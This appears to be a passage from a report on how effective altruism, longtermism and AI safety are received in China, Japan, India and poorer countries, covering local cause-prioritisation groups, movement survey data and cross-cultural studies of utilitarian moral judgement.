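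Concordia AI is a Beijing social enterprise founded by Brian Tse, a former policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which was originally at Oxford. In *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Tse says that AlphaGo's victory at Go drew him to AI governance. He describes Concordia's work in terms that would suit a standards body as well as a longtermist charity: it helps to write safety standards and policy, helps companies adopt safety practices, and brings Chinese and foreign experts together.

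Concordia also organised a lecture series on alignment, with speakers including Paul Christiano and Max Tegmark, and translated alignment papers to publicise it. Its analyst answered the question on the Effective Altruism Forum, so the organisation was not avoiding effective altruists. But the analyst's examples were all about AI and included no argument from future generations. The person who had asked the question, jskatt, wrote that nobody needs to know about longtermism to see why alignment matters, and that technical material should be translated before general effective-altruist ideas.

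### A hard word to translate

Some effective altruists had decided years earlier to go slowly in China. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, had lived there for almost a year. In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*, Todd (2018) argued that a bad first impression can last for years, and that censorship raises that risk in China.

The first Chinese translation of "effective altruism" used a word for "altruism" that implied great self-sacrifice, and the whole phrase sounded foreign and rather like a political ideology, which the government might dislike. One possible translation of "existential risk" closely resembled the title of a computer game. Todd suggested quoting Mozi instead of Peter Singer. Mozi was a Chinese philosopher of around 400 BC who taught universal concern for all people. Todd also thought the usual appeal to give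 to charities in Africa would not work, because few Chinese donors gave abroad and foreign charities could not legally raise funds in China.

Todd recommended finding a few people who understood both effective altruism and China, and building a community of about a hundred before writing anything for it. He asked readers to imagine what MacAskill would have written if he had been Chinese. He later thought he might have been too negative about smaller, culturally closer countries, and said he favoured expansion led by native speakers more than before. He praised the Tianxia Fellowship in China as a good example.

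If organisers followed this advice, few Chinese researchers would have encountered a public campaign for longtermism, and the absence of a backlash would be weak evidence of whether they liked it. Some of the literature did reach them. *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, has been translated into Chinese. So has *Understanding 'longtermism'*, in which Torres (2022), one of the fiercest critics of longtermism, calls it a bizarre and dangerous ideology fuelled by eugenics and capitalism.

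The harshest Chinese account of effective altruism is Lao Mein's *AI Safety in China* (2023), in which the problem is "the idea of altruism itself". Lao Mein reported that many Chinese people think it childish to go to college in order to change the world, and regard volunteering and donating as naive. Memories of poverty were one reason. Lao Mein, whose family had once lived on a fraction of $12,000 a year, saw no reason to give hard-earned money to people living better than that. A reader suggested that many families also remembered being duped by people who claimed to act for the common good.

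Lao Mein did not find Chinese colleagues hostile to AI safety. When they heard about the risk, they usually found it interesting, said they would consider changing jobs if a company paid well for safety work, and went back to their tasks. Lao Mein therefore wanted funders to stop paying for outreach and instead hire Chinese researchers at high salaries to work on alignment. Lao Mein also thought Chinese researchers found it "extremely repugnant" to require recruits to promise never to work on making AI more capable.

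Other readers disputed much of this. One, who had left China by 2015, knew many young Chinese people who valued altruism and wanted to do good. This reader had recently given a Chinese magazine an interview about AI safety that drew more than 100,000 views on WeChat, and said all the comments were positive. A few people then got in touch to express interest in effective altruism or AI safety. Another reader complained that Lao Mein offered almost no evidence, and a third blamed the language barrier for the lack of activity. These are a handful of people describing their own acquaintances, and in a country as large as China they could all be right about the people they know.

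Lao Mein was too pessimistic about AI safety in China. In April 2023, Lao Mein saw no Chinese AI safety field after more than five years of effort, and expected that another five years of the same approach would not produce one. In 2025, Tse counted about 31 groups in China that had published several papers on AI safety. That growth is consistent with Lao Mein's view that AI safety could do without effective altruism, but it does not show that the field's association with effective altruism had been holding it back, because AI itself had also changed a great deal in the meantime.

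### Japan

Todd listed Japanese with Chinese, Russian and Arabic as the languages in which effective altruists should wait longest before promoting their ideas. Japanese researchers were already thinking about advanced AI in their own way. Hiroshi Yamakawa, who is associated with the Japanese non-profit AI Alignment Network, spent years leading an effort to build general AI modelled on the brain. He has since promoted research on "post-singularity symbiosis". He takes seriously the possibility that people will not be able to control a superintelligence, and asks how humanity could survive and live well alongside one.

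Yamakawa shares the longtermists' concern for humanity's survival, but he treats life alongside a more powerful intelligence as something to prepare for. Longtermists usually count a permanent AI takeover as an existential catastrophe even if some people survive it, a view Forethought illustrates by comparison with giant pandas. Zeng also proposes symbiosis, and neither version requires adding up future lives, but Zeng starts from trust in advanced AI, while Yamakawa starts from the chance that control will fail.

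One researcher's programme cannot show whether his colleagues in Tokyo or Kyoto find longtermism attractive or off-putting, or how many of them have come across it.

### India

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The series began in 2023 as the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. The French hosts had already dropped "safety" from the name when they held the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, so the Indian title isn't clear evidence that India rejected the earlier emphasis. The choice of title is evidence of what host governments wanted to discuss, but not of how Indian researchers or policy analysts reacted to talk of extinction.

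Some Indian and Japanese scientists have taken part in international work on the most serious risks. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony contributed to the 2024 interim international scientific report on AI safety. Zeng also contributed to the report and cites it in work with colleagues. The report reviews the state of the evidence, so contributing to it does not imply a view about longtermist ethics.

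Araujo reported that professors, some of them in India, compared AI safety to a doomsday cult. This hints at distrust of the AI safety community in India, but not at the reason for it.

### Do other traditions fear powerful beings less?

In *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, Younas (2025), a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argues that the fear of AI as a dangerous new species is far from universal. Younas says that many religious and cultural traditions contain powerful non-human beings that live among people, serve a purpose and then change or withdraw, and that their arrival calls for humility and moral reflection instead of panic. The examples include Islamic beliefs about the end times, Confucian ideas of harmony, and African and Indigenous American traditions in which people and spirits have duties to each other.

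Younas bases this claim on readings of traditions, not on data about researchers. In the part of the paper labelled empirical, Younas interprets more than 100 sets of AI ethics principles and concludes that governments and companies around the world endorse similar values, such as fairness and safety. The paper does not test whether anyone finds powerful machines less frightening.

Some of the readings are also doubtful. The Dajjal, one of the Islamic figures, is a great deceiver whom many Muslims expect to bring a terrible trial before the end of the world. Placing him within a divine plan does not make him harmless. Younas also mentions the dinosaurs as powerful creatures that came and went without a moral apocalypse, but they went extinct, which is what people who worry about AI fear will happen to humans.

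A similar argument about China is somewhat better supported. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center, reports that many Chinese philosophers are less alarmed by AI than their Western counterparts. Song traces this to Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism, none of which places humans above everything else in the universe, but also says that many of the philosophers doubt that machines will surpass human intelligence. People can doubt this without drawing on an ancient tradition, as many American computer scientists have. Song drew on a project that *Context and Inquiry* describes as 18 months of discussions among philosophers. They are experts on the traditions, but people who build AI may not share their views.

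A further difficulty, according to Big Think, is that early followers of these schools often criticized machines. In the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist classic, an old gardener refuses a device for drawing water because he thinks using machines gives people a scheming heart. Someone looking for a Chinese tradition of distrusting technology could start with this story.

The survey evidence fits optimism about AI's benefits better than denial of its dangers. Two thirds of Zeng and Sun's Chinese respondents said that strong AI threatens human existence. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, and 80 per cent agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Tse offers an economic explanation rather than a Confucian one. His parents were born in Fujian province around the 1960s, and in their lifetime China's output per person has grown more than 140-fold,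 while extreme poverty has fallen from about 88 per cent in the early 1980s to almost nothing. People who have seen that much improvement may expect the next technology to help them too, even if they think it could also kill them.

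## How do effective altruism groups in poorer countries choose their causes?

People who join an effective altruism group in Manila or Bogotá have already agreed to compare problems by how much good extra work on each would do. The movement asks them to do this without favouring their own country or a favourite cause. But they live among urgent problems, and most of their influence is at home, where they know the officials and speak the languages. Their choices are therefore a useful test of whether AI remains the top priority when people who like the method apply it in a poorer country.

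After taking effective altruism's introductory course, a Ugandan who works on fish welfare and food systems described doubts about AI safety and longtermism on the movement's forum. AI safety had at first sounded to the participant "more like science fiction than philanthropy". After reading more, the participant could see why people worried, but still asked whether AI was getting too much attention compared with malnutrition and dirty water. Longtermism seemed to the participant like a luxury in a country where, by their figures, rabies kills more than 1,500 people a year and malnutrition has stunted 41 per cent of children.

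Some of the participant's doubts had nothing to do with the far future. In the post, they mentioned a scandal over $1.6 million of malaria aid to Uganda and said that children treated for worms often catch them again if they have no clean water. Effective altruists should welcome objections like these, because bednets save lives only if they are delivered. Another forum member replied that people in the movement had argued over the same questions for about twenty years and still disagreed. The participant, who took the danger fairly seriously but doubted the ethics, found this reassuring, liked the community and was keen to stay involved.

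### Good for the country, or good from the country?

Groups call their work on choosing causes local priorities research. In 2020 an organiser at EA Singapore described it as working out which problems matter most in a local context, so that people can have the most impact both locally and globally.

A later forum post argues that this definition mixes two aims: doing the most good anywhere in the world with the skills, money and contacts that a group's members happen to have, and doing the most good for people in the group's own country. The post uses "local priorities research" only for work on the second aim. It calls fitting global priorities to local resources "contextualization research", a term its inventor admits is not ideal.

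The two aims can lead to very different advice. A Filipino who works on pandemic preparedness may stop an outbreak from reaching Indonesia, but someone concerned only with the Philippines would not count that as a benefit. A Filipino who wants to help only the Philippines might do best by taking a well-paid job in Canada and donating to charities at home.

In some places the aims coincide. Malaria prevention in Burkina Faso is a priority by either standard, as is AI safety in the United States, so an effective altruist in San Francisco hardly faces this tension. According to the post, the aims are likely to coincide fairly often in India, Pakistan and Nigeria, where very many people are poor, but seldom in Latin America. It cites a preliminary analysis in which health programmes in Nigeria were about ten times as cost-effective as those in Colombia. On that estimate, a Colombian who values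 everyone equally should donate to Nigeria.

### How EA Philippines went about it

Kate Lupango, Tanya Quijano and Brian Tan founded EA Philippines in November 2018. *EA Philippines 2020 Annual Report* (Tan, 2021) says they started their own research because the careers charity 80,000 Hours wrote mainly for people in rich, English-speaking countries, and most members could follow its advice only by studying or working abroad. One forum user searched the charity's job board for the roles with the "biggest impact" and found 15 in low- and middle-income countries and 336 in rich ones.

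A group begins by listing problems. EA Philippines' founders listed theirs in a spreadsheet, *Cause Prioritization and High-Impact Careers Research* (2020), alongside organisations, jobs and ideas for new charities. The group's report identified 11 possible focus areas, ranging from poverty in the Philippines to building the effective altruism movement there. The list matters because a group can't rank a problem it has left off. When EA Malaysia (2021) published a similar report, a reader asked whether the group had considered climate change or the country's response to COVID-19.

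Groups usually then score each problem for scale, neglectedness and tractability. This can be quick, especially if the organisers already have a view. The EA Singapore organiser was already convinced that the group should focus on AI risk and farm animals. The first ranking, in March 2020, took the organiser 12 hours, and writing a guide to careers in AI alignment then took 106 hours.

Finally, the group checks whether members can find relevant jobs and donors at home. Tan thought Filipinos were better placed to raise money for charities in the Philippines than for the movement's recommended charities abroad. People also kept asking the group where to give locally, so a team of five spent more than 60 hours researching and interviewing charities and drew up a tentative list of recommendations.

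The table below uses invented numbers to show how these checks can change a ranking. A member in Manila is choosing between three careers.

| Cause | Scale × neglectedness × tractability | Chance of suitable work at home | Score if she stays | Share of benefit going to Filipinos | Score counting only Filipinos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 10 × 8 × 3 = 240 | 10% | 24 | 2% | 0.5 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 7 × 6 × 4 = 168 | 50% | 84 | 10% | 8.4 |
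| Tobacco control | 3 × 5 × 6 = 90 | 80% | 72 | 100% | 72 |

AI safety ranks first if she can work anywhere, pandemic preparedness if she has to stay, and tobacco control if she counts only benefits to Filipinos. Her opinion of AI is the same throughout. If employers abroad began hiring remotely and her chance of an AI safety job rose from 10 to 40 per cent, AI safety would score 96 and rank first again, even if she stayed in Manila. A group may therefore rank AI low on its list of careers because of the job market rather than its members' ethics.

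### Is local research worth the trouble?

The main argument for local research is that it improves career advice. The Singapore organiser was about 70 per cent confident that the guides would help members move into more useful work. Local research may also make a group more persuasive, since people may be more open to a suggestion that they help another country if it comes from someone who has studied their own country's problems. People can also often influence policy at home when they have no chance of influencing it elsewhere. One forum user suggested that a Brazilian would find it easier to improve Brazil's government than America's, even though American politics affects more people.

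The main argument against recruiting people through local causes is that a group may fill up with members who care only about those causes. By the movement's own estimates, this could mean doing a tenth as much good or less. When EA Philippines asked for comments on its charity list, for example, it worried that readers might think effective altruism was mostly about donating to health charities, and overlook careers and longtermist causes.

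The experience of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives poor people cash, supports both sides. Its programme for American families raised $114.3 million, about twice as much as its COVID-19 programme in Africa, although the same money goes much further in Africa. But the charity says the American programme brought in new donors who then gave abroad.

There is little evidence that the research changes what people do. Tan listed a few signs that the career research was useful but called them weak. Samantha Ackary, a former co-director of EA Philippines, is more positive in *Mapping the Most Neglected High Impact Opportunities in the Philippines*, a 2026 funding request. She writes that Filipinos have founded organisations working on biosecurity, AI safety, animal welfare and mental health, and that research within the community prompted several of them. She was raising money for more such research,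 so she had a reason to present it favourably.

A more ambitious proposal is to use regional research to look for long-term causes that the whole world has missed. The forum post *Is region-level cause prioritization research valuable to spot promising long-term priority causes*, by an organiser who hoped to see such research in South America, points out that groups in poorer countries had drawn up lists of causes surprisingly different from the movement's global list. Perhaps effective altruists could stay neutral between causes and still keep a portfolio of regional priorities. Guesses about the distant future might also need fewer strong assumptions if they covered a smaller area.

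One reader objected that good causes are hardly ever specific to one country. The reader argued that countries suit a cause because of general features, such as being rich, being corrupt or eating a lot of meat, and that about five countries usually share each feature. The reader then matched causes to countries, listing advanced AI under the United States, China and Britain. Others replied with counterexamples, including Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the civil war in Cameroon, and the reader agreed that most wars probably require local knowledge. The objection is a good reason not to expect a great undiscovered cause in Bolivia, but a weaker reason to leave the ranking of causes to people in Oxford, who may know very little about how a problem works there.

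### Do members in poorer countries rank AI lower?

EA Philippines surveyed its community in November 2020 and received 34 replies, mostly from a pool of 58 people whom the organisers considered engaged enough with the group or its student chapter. Seventy-one per cent of respondents said the global movement should prioritize climate change. Global health tied for second with improving rationality and decision-making, mental health came fourth, and AI was not in the top four. A shortage of local AI jobs cannot easily explain this, because the question was about the movement's priorities, not the members' own careers. Global health came first among the causes respondents themselves planned to work on, donate to or volunteer for.

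Effective altruists as a whole give quite different answers. Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* reports that AI risk and global health shared first place when about 1,850 people in the movement rated a list of causes. Thirty-five per cent called AI a top priority, and climate change and mental health came last. Timing explains part of the contrast, because interest in climate change peaked across the movement in 2020. The Filipino respondents were also young, with a median age of 22, and most had discovered effective altruism within the previous two years.

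The 2024 survey's regional figures are only weak evidence about poorer countries. Members in Britain and continental Europe rated AI risk higher than members in the United States or the rest of the world, though AI and global health were near the top everywhere. But more than two fifths of the "rest of the world" group came from Canada and Australia. Only about 7 per cent of all respondents lived in low- and middle-income countries, and half of those were in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines. When a reader asked for separate results for poorer countries, the survey team said it would think about how to provide them, but warned that these countries differ greatly from one another.

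Americans also rated AI lower than Europeans did, so national income does not explain the pattern very well. Involvement in the movement may explain more. Pedersen and Moss found that it predicted people's priorities better than age, gender or ethnicity. Highly engaged members rated AI higher, while less engaged members gave more weight to climate change and global health. In Britain 41 per cent of respondents were highly engaged, compared with 24 per cent in the United States and 25 per cent in the rest of the world. Involvement may persuade people that AI matters, or people who doubt it may never become very involved.

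Pedersen and Moss found that living outside the United States seemed to affect ratings of AI risk, climate change, mental health and other existential risks. They dropped this comparison because a few unusual countries, such as the Philippines and India, probably accounted for the result. The Philippine survey makes it plausible that Filipinos were unusual partly because they rated AI risk lower, but it cannot establish this because it had 34 replies and took place four years earlier.

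Doubts about longtermism are common throughout the movement, in the United States as well as in poorer countries. Members who took the 2024 survey were neutral on average about whether effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, with one cluster agreeing and another disagreeing. Those who agreed tended to rate AI higher. *EA Survey 2022 Geography* found that members in Britain were among the most longtermist in their choice of causes, and significantly more so than members in the United States.

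### Whom is the movement trying to reach?

An organiser who grew up in South Africa and had lived in Boston for about seven years wrote an unhappy forum post about what the method implied for people like the writer. The post describes two strategies for building the movement. "Global EA" means spreading the ideas as widely as possible, because anyone can learn to do more good. "Narrow EA" means looking for a small number of influential or exceptionally promising people, most of whom are in a few rich countries and China.

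The writer used to believe in the global strategy but had come to favour the narrow one. As money moved to AI and biosecurity, people far from the main centres had less chance of contributing cost-effectively. Flying someone from India or South Africa to a conference in Britain or America often cost about four times as much as bringing someone local. The writer felt guilty about the money the movement had spent on their career, and thought a graduate from Boston could have done the same work. The writer asks funders to say openly which strategy they are following.

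The post is by someone from a middle-income country who accepted the movement's reasoning even though it counted against their own place in the movement. Critics, by contrast, usually accuse effective altruists of neglecting poor countries because they care too little about them. The writer admits that there is little empirical evidence for the post's claims and that it may underestimate the value of diversity. One reader replied that when everyone who gains power comes from the same privileged minority, they may unintentionally use it for themselves.

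In a more hopeful career guide, effective altruists from India, Malaysia and Colombia advise people from low- and middle-income countries to build skills first, and then usually to work on global problems instead of local ones, since the world's most important problem is unlikely to be only in their own country. They make an exception for people with unusually good local knowledge or contacts, especially in countries as large as India or Brazil, where one policy can reach hundreds of millions of people.

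The guide treats the current ranking of causes as open to revision. Most of the people who run the movement's main organisations are white men from rich countries, and the guide's writers expect better decisions if more people from poorer countries join those organisations. Newcomers would have to enter these institutions before they could correct them, and the guide recommends fluent English, international conferences and perhaps years of training. It concedes that many people in poorer countries lack the means to spend that long preparing. Its writers disagreed about which paths were best.

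In *Evidence of Poor Cross-Cultural Interactions in the EA community*, Yi-Yang (2024) concluded that poor cross-cultural interactions are probably "a common but minor problem" for most non-Western members. Yi-Yang had felt annoyed by some encounters with Westerners and wondered whether others felt the same, so gathered evidence from seven sources, including interviews, a focus group and surveys. Yi-Yang was looking for subtle acts of exclusion, such as Westerners unconsciously taking over the norms of a group in which they are guests.

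In the 2022 survey, the 219 respondents who identified as more non-Western were slightly more satisfied with the community than the 2,251 who identified as more Western (7.55 versus 7.17 out of 10). In 21 interviews, 19 people said almost all their dealings with Westerners in the movement were neutral or positive. This is fairly good evidence that non-Western members do not generally distrust the community. But people who felt excluded may have left before anyone could ask them, and "non-Western" includes members from rich countries such as Singapore.

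### As the movement turned towards AI

In *Focus group study of Non-Western EAs' experiences with Western EAs*, one participant complained that "AI risk is crowding out other issues" and that organisers who did not focus on AI safety had limited funding. Another found it awkward to attend conferences where some people got money very easily and others struggled. These are only two participants' views, but later grants give some support to the complaint about funding.

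EA Philippines had a community building grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) from October 2020 to January 2022, then money from another of the movement's funds until 2023. In its 2024 funding appeal, the group proposed hourly salaries 40 per cent lower than before. It remained active, and Ackary and Bonoan (2025), in *EA Philippines Progress Report Briefer*, count more than 69 Filipinos at a 2024 conference in Singapore. Members were leading projects in AI safety, animal welfare, public health and mental health, so the group had not narrowed its interests to AI.

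A similar group starting today could not get the grant that EA Philippines once had. CEA's *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program* lists eleven recipients for 2026 and says the programme remains closed to new applicants. Ten are effective altruism groups in rich countries. The only one in a poorer country is AI Safety India, which is named after its cause rather than the movement. CEA was reorganising the programme because it wanted projects that could scale up, and did not give AI as a reason. Other national groups can still apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund.

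A forum writer observed that 80,000 Hours and Forethought were increasingly moving from comparing causes to working on AI safety, and asked why people who work on something else should still belong to the effective altruism movement. The shift affects groups in poorer countries because many of them based their own lists of problems on the one from 80,000 Hours. As 80,000 Hours concentrates more on AI, these groups will have to follow it or do more of the comparison themselves.

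Ackary wants to do more of it in the Philippines. She suspects that starting from global lists has left blind spots, and that Filipinos are already drawn to politics, governance, education and fighting corruption but lack the support to act. She asked for $940 to interview 8 to 12 people and write up one neglected cause as a trial. The money would cover about 46 hours of her time, plus transport and transcription. Some interviewees will come from outside the movement, because effective altruists who learned to rank causes from the same sources might only tell her what she already believes.

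## Do people outside the English-speaking West reason in a less utilitarian way?

The objections from Brazil, Nigeria and China may arise because people there have a different moral psychology. If fewer of them believe that the number of lives at stake should settle what is right, an argument that multiplies lives by probabilities will persuade fewer of them, however well someone presents it. Psychologists have tested part of this idea on tens of thousands of people and found differences between countries, especially within Asia. But the differences are mainly in how willing people are to harm one person to save others, which effective altruists seldom ask anyone to do.

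### Three ways to save five people

Most of the evidence comes from the trolley problem, a thought experiment that grew out of a 1967 article by the philosopher Philippa Foot. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) used three versions of it in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. In each version, a man can either do nothing while a runaway boxcar kills five people, or act and cause the death of one.

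- Switch: he flips a switch that sends the boxcar onto a side track, where it kills one person.
- Loop: he flips the same switch, but the side track curves back towards the five. They survive only because the boxcar hits the one person and stops.
- Footbridge: he pushes a large person off a bridge onto the track, and that person's body slows the boxcar before it reaches the five.

Someone who counted only lives would act every time, since acting saves five people and kills one in all three dilemmas. But in the switch dilemma the death is a side effect, and the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty. In the footbridge dilemma the man uses somebody's body, with his own hands, as a means of saving the five. The loop dilemma falls between the two, because he needs the body but doesn't touch anyone.

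Awad and colleagues collected their answers through the Moral Machine, a popular website about the ethics of self-driving cars. Between June 2017 and March 2019, about 70,000 visitors from 42 countries answered all three dilemmas in one of ten languages. Averaged across countries, 81 per cent would act in the switch dilemma, 72 per cent in the loop and 51 per cent on the footbridge. The order was the same in every country. It is therefore hard to argue that some cultures decide by counting deaths and others by following rules, because people everywhere seem to care about both how many die and how.

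### Where people are less willing

Overall willingness varied much more. The Max Planck Society's *Sacrifice one person in order to save five?* (2020) gives some country figures. The table lists them alongside those from an older survey by Ahlenius and the Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö, who used random samples of about 1,000 people per country.

| Survey | Participants | Would act: switch | Would act: footbridge |
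|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues | Average of 42 countries | 81% | 51% |
| Awad and colleagues | Germany | 82% | 49% |
| Awad and colleagues | China | 58% | 32% |
| Ahlenius and Tännsjö | United States | 81% | 39% |
| Ahlenius and Tännsjö | China | 52% | 22% |

Both surveys found Chinese participants clearly less willing to sacrifice one person. But results from China do not generalise well to the rest of Asia. In Vietnam, 66 per cent of participants would push the man off the footbridge, more than twice the share in China and well above the share in Germany. Awad and colleagues note that the United States is among the most willing Western countries, while China and Japan are among the least willing Eastern ones. Psychologists who compared only these countries have therefore probably exaggerated the difference between East and West.

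German participants were about as willing to divert the boxcar as the average participant elsewhere. This is also surprising if one expects the German public to think like the judges who ruled on hijacked aircraft.

Awad and colleagues' participants were volunteers and were not typical of the general population. Of the roughly 20,000 who filled in an optional questionnaire, three quarters were men, three quarters were under 32 and 73 per cent had been to college. Young people seem to accept the footbridge sacrifice more readily than older people do, which may help explain why the average was as high as 51 per cent. The survey's 42 countries include Mexico, Brazil, Argentina and Colombia but none in Africa, so its results cannot help explain what organisers heard in Nigeria or South Africa.

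### What will other people think of me?

Awad and colleagues link the national differences to relational mobility, meaning how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Where it is low, people keep the same friends and associates for life and have few chances to replace them. Earlier experiments had shown that people trust someone less, and are less keen to have them as a partner, if that person would sacrifice one person to save five. Giving the utilitarian answer would then be riskier in societies with low relational mobility, because any relationships lost as a result would be hard to replace.

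The figures fit this idea. Across the 23 countries with data on relational mobility, its correlation with willingness to act was 0.67 for the switch, 0.56 for the loop and 0.64 for the footbridge, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The link remained after the researchers controlled for individualism, national income and religiosity. However, Asian countries accounted for most of the link, and the reported statistics imply that there were only six of them. The experiments on trust also took place in Western societies with high relational mobility, so they did not show that people in Japan or China distrust someone who would act. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, told the Max Planck Society that it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

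If the explanation is right, some people in low-mobility countries may privately think the man should act but avoid saying so. But participants answered on their own computers and phones, so they had little reason to hide their opinions from friends. Awad and colleagues suggest that social pressure may even make the idea of sacrificing someone morally unthinkable.

Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, studied the influence of other people's opinions more directly. They gave 94 English and 94 Chinese participants switch and footbridge dilemmas, some involving deaths and others injuries. For each dilemma, participants first estimated how many people out of 100 would find the sacrifice morally acceptable, then rated how likely they would be to act themselves, from 0 to 100 per cent.

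Both groups rated their own likelihood of acting below the share of people they expected to approve. The gap was larger among the Chinese participants, whose estimates of other people's approval were similar to the other group's but who were less likely to say they would act. The groups differed in the switch dilemma but hardly at all in the footbridge dilemma. Jiang and Harvey suggest that Chinese participants gave more weight to the people who would disapprove, but they call this speculative.

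The study is small, and the overall difference between the English and Chinese participants was not statistically significant. The Chinese participants were also 13 years younger on average, and about half of those recruited had come through acquaintances. Still, an earlier study that Jiang and Harvey cite supports their interpretation. Chinese participants in that study who declined to flip the switch most often explained that they had no right to intervene, which someone can believe while still thinking that five deaths are much worse than one.

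Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, expected people in collectivist countries to be less willing to accept sacrificing one person to save several, partly because earlier work suggested that such people feel more empathic concern. They found no evidence of a link between collectivism and this willingness in answers from 27,502 people in 45 countries.

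The study found that people in Eastern, Southern and Western countries alike disliked using physical force. In the trolley dilemmas, participants rated the sacrifice lower on a nine-point scale if the person acting had to use force, by 0.59 points in Western countries, 0.85 in Eastern ones and 1.10 in Southern ones. In Western countries, force also mattered more when the victim's death was the means of saving the others. The evidence for that pattern was inconclusive in Eastern countries and mixed in Southern ones.

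Bago and colleagues found no link with collectivism, but this is only weak evidence that none exists. They excluded 81 per cent of participants from their main analysis, most often because the participants already knew such dilemmas. For one experiment they wanted 1,800 people from each group of countries but had 323 from the Eastern group. Still, the result should make people cautious about the common claim that collectivist cultures reject utilitarian reasoning.

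### Harming one person and helping strangers

Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) argue in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* that trolley researchers have studied only half of utilitarian thinking, arguably the less important half. The dilemmas test whether people accept instrumental harm, harming one person to help others. Researchers can learn little from them about impartial beneficence, the equal concern for distant people that effective altruists ask for. For example, a person can refuse to push anyone off a bridge and still give half their income to strangers.

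Peter Singer's critics and admirers have often responded to different parts of his work. In March 2017, disability activists stopped him from speaking by video link to an effective altruism club at a Canadian university. They objected to his views on killing severely disabled newborns, whereas his writing about charity had inspired the founders to start the club.

Kahane and colleagues developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure the two halves separately. They started with more than 200 statements from earlier research and philosophy, had eleven philosophers (including Singer) review the most promising, and tested them on people recruited online. They kept nine statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five are about impartial beneficence, for example that it is "morally wrong to keep money that one doesn't really need" if one could donate it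 to effective causes. Four are about instrumental harm, for example that it is right to harm an innocent person if this is a necessary means to helping several others.

Scores on impartial beneficence and instrumental harm had a correlation of only 0.14, so a person's score on one barely predicts their score on the other. In a sample of 282 people, 117 scored above the midpoint on impartial beneficence, and 67 of those scored below it on instrumental harm. People who scored high on impartial beneficence tended to be more empathetic, more religious and more concerned about future generations, while those who scored high on instrumental harm tended to have less empathy and less concern for future generations.

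Most people in a country could therefore refuse to push the man off the bridge and still care about distant strangers. In the 45-country data, Bago and colleagues found that acceptance of the sacrifice correlated with instrumental harm at 0.40 to 0.45, but with impartial beneficence at only 0.05 to 0.20. Even at 0.20, one measure accounts for just 4 per cent of the variation in the other. Since the longtermist case for AI safety depends on impartial beneficence, Chinese respondents' low acceptance of the sacrifice is very weak evidence that Chinese people would reject that case.

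Moral philosophers are an exception. Kahane and colleagues found that the two attitudes were closely associated in a sample of academics and graduate students specialising in moral philosophy, probably because utilitarianism combines both in a single theory and philosophers are expected to be consistent. A German ethicist who objects to sacrificing some people to save others may therefore be more likely to reject the whole theory than a German engineer with the same objection.

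### Comparing scores across languages

Data on where people score lowest on impartial beneficence seem to exist, because Bago and colleagues gave their participants the Oxford scale. In *Structural Validity Evidence for the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale Across 15 Languages*, Oshiro, McAuliffe and colleagues used those data to check whether researchers can fairly compare scores from 14 translations with scores from the English original.

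The researchers checked whether the statements fell into the same two groups in each language, whether each statement was as closely related to its group as in English, and then whether people with the same underlying attitude gave the same answers in both languages. A difference in average scores means little unless the translation passes all three tests, and none did. The French, Italian, Slovak, Spanish and Turkish versions passed the first two, the Russian version passed only the first, and the other eight, including the Chinese and German ones, failed the first.

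For one item on the scale, respondents rate how far they agree that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone whose kidneys have failed. A person might disagree because they care less about strangers, or because they distrust their local hospitals. If distrust is more common in one country, its average score will be lower even if people there care about strangers just as much. Ranking Germans, Chinese and Americans by their scores would therefore mix differences in morality with differences in things like trust in hospitals.

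Comparisons within one language look more reliable. *Oxford Utilitarianism Scale* reports that its Spanish version of the scale, tested on 3,427 people in Spain, Chile and Colombia, worked comparably in all three countries.

A better German version is now also available. Ambrasė, Hendrickx and colleagues (2025), in *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale*, tested a new translation on 378 people in 2019, and the answers fell into the two expected groups. The participants' mean age was 25, and two thirds had a degree. A separate sample of 348 people, questioned after the COVID-19 pandemic, agreed less with impartial beneficence.

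That decline suggests that a national average can change within a few years and is not a fixed feature of a culture. But the two samples contained different people. The researchers also questioned 39 other people, whose views stayed stable between the restrictions of late 2020 and the period after the pandemic. The researchers did not compare Germans with anyone else, so their results don't show whether Germans are more or less utilitarian than the British.

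The largest study to use the scale in Latin America also took place during the pandemic. For *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2021) gave it to 15,420 people in ten Spanish-speaking countries. The correlation between the scale's two halves was 0.13, almost the same as Kahane and colleagues had found. Participants also judged five pandemic dilemmas, such as whether hospitals short of ventilators should put younger patients first and whether officials should use private data to trace the virus.

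People who scored high on either acceptance of instrumental harm or impartial beneficence tended to put public health ahead of privacy, business and loyalty to friends. But those who accepted instrumental harm also tended to favour younger patients and to accept weaker protection for animals if it would speed up a vaccine, while those who scored high on impartial beneficence tended to oppose both. Navajas and colleagues then found the same two patterns in a representative sample of 1,300 Americans. Moral attitudes therefore seem to be related to one another in much the same way in Latin America and the United States, although this does not show that they are equally strong in both places.

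The ventilator question also shows why impartial beneficence is not enough to make someone an effective altruist. Giving the ventilator to the patient with the most years left to live resembles giving money to the charity that saves the most lives, yet the people in this study who were most committed to equal concern for everyone tended to dislike such choices.

### What predicts interest in effective altruism?

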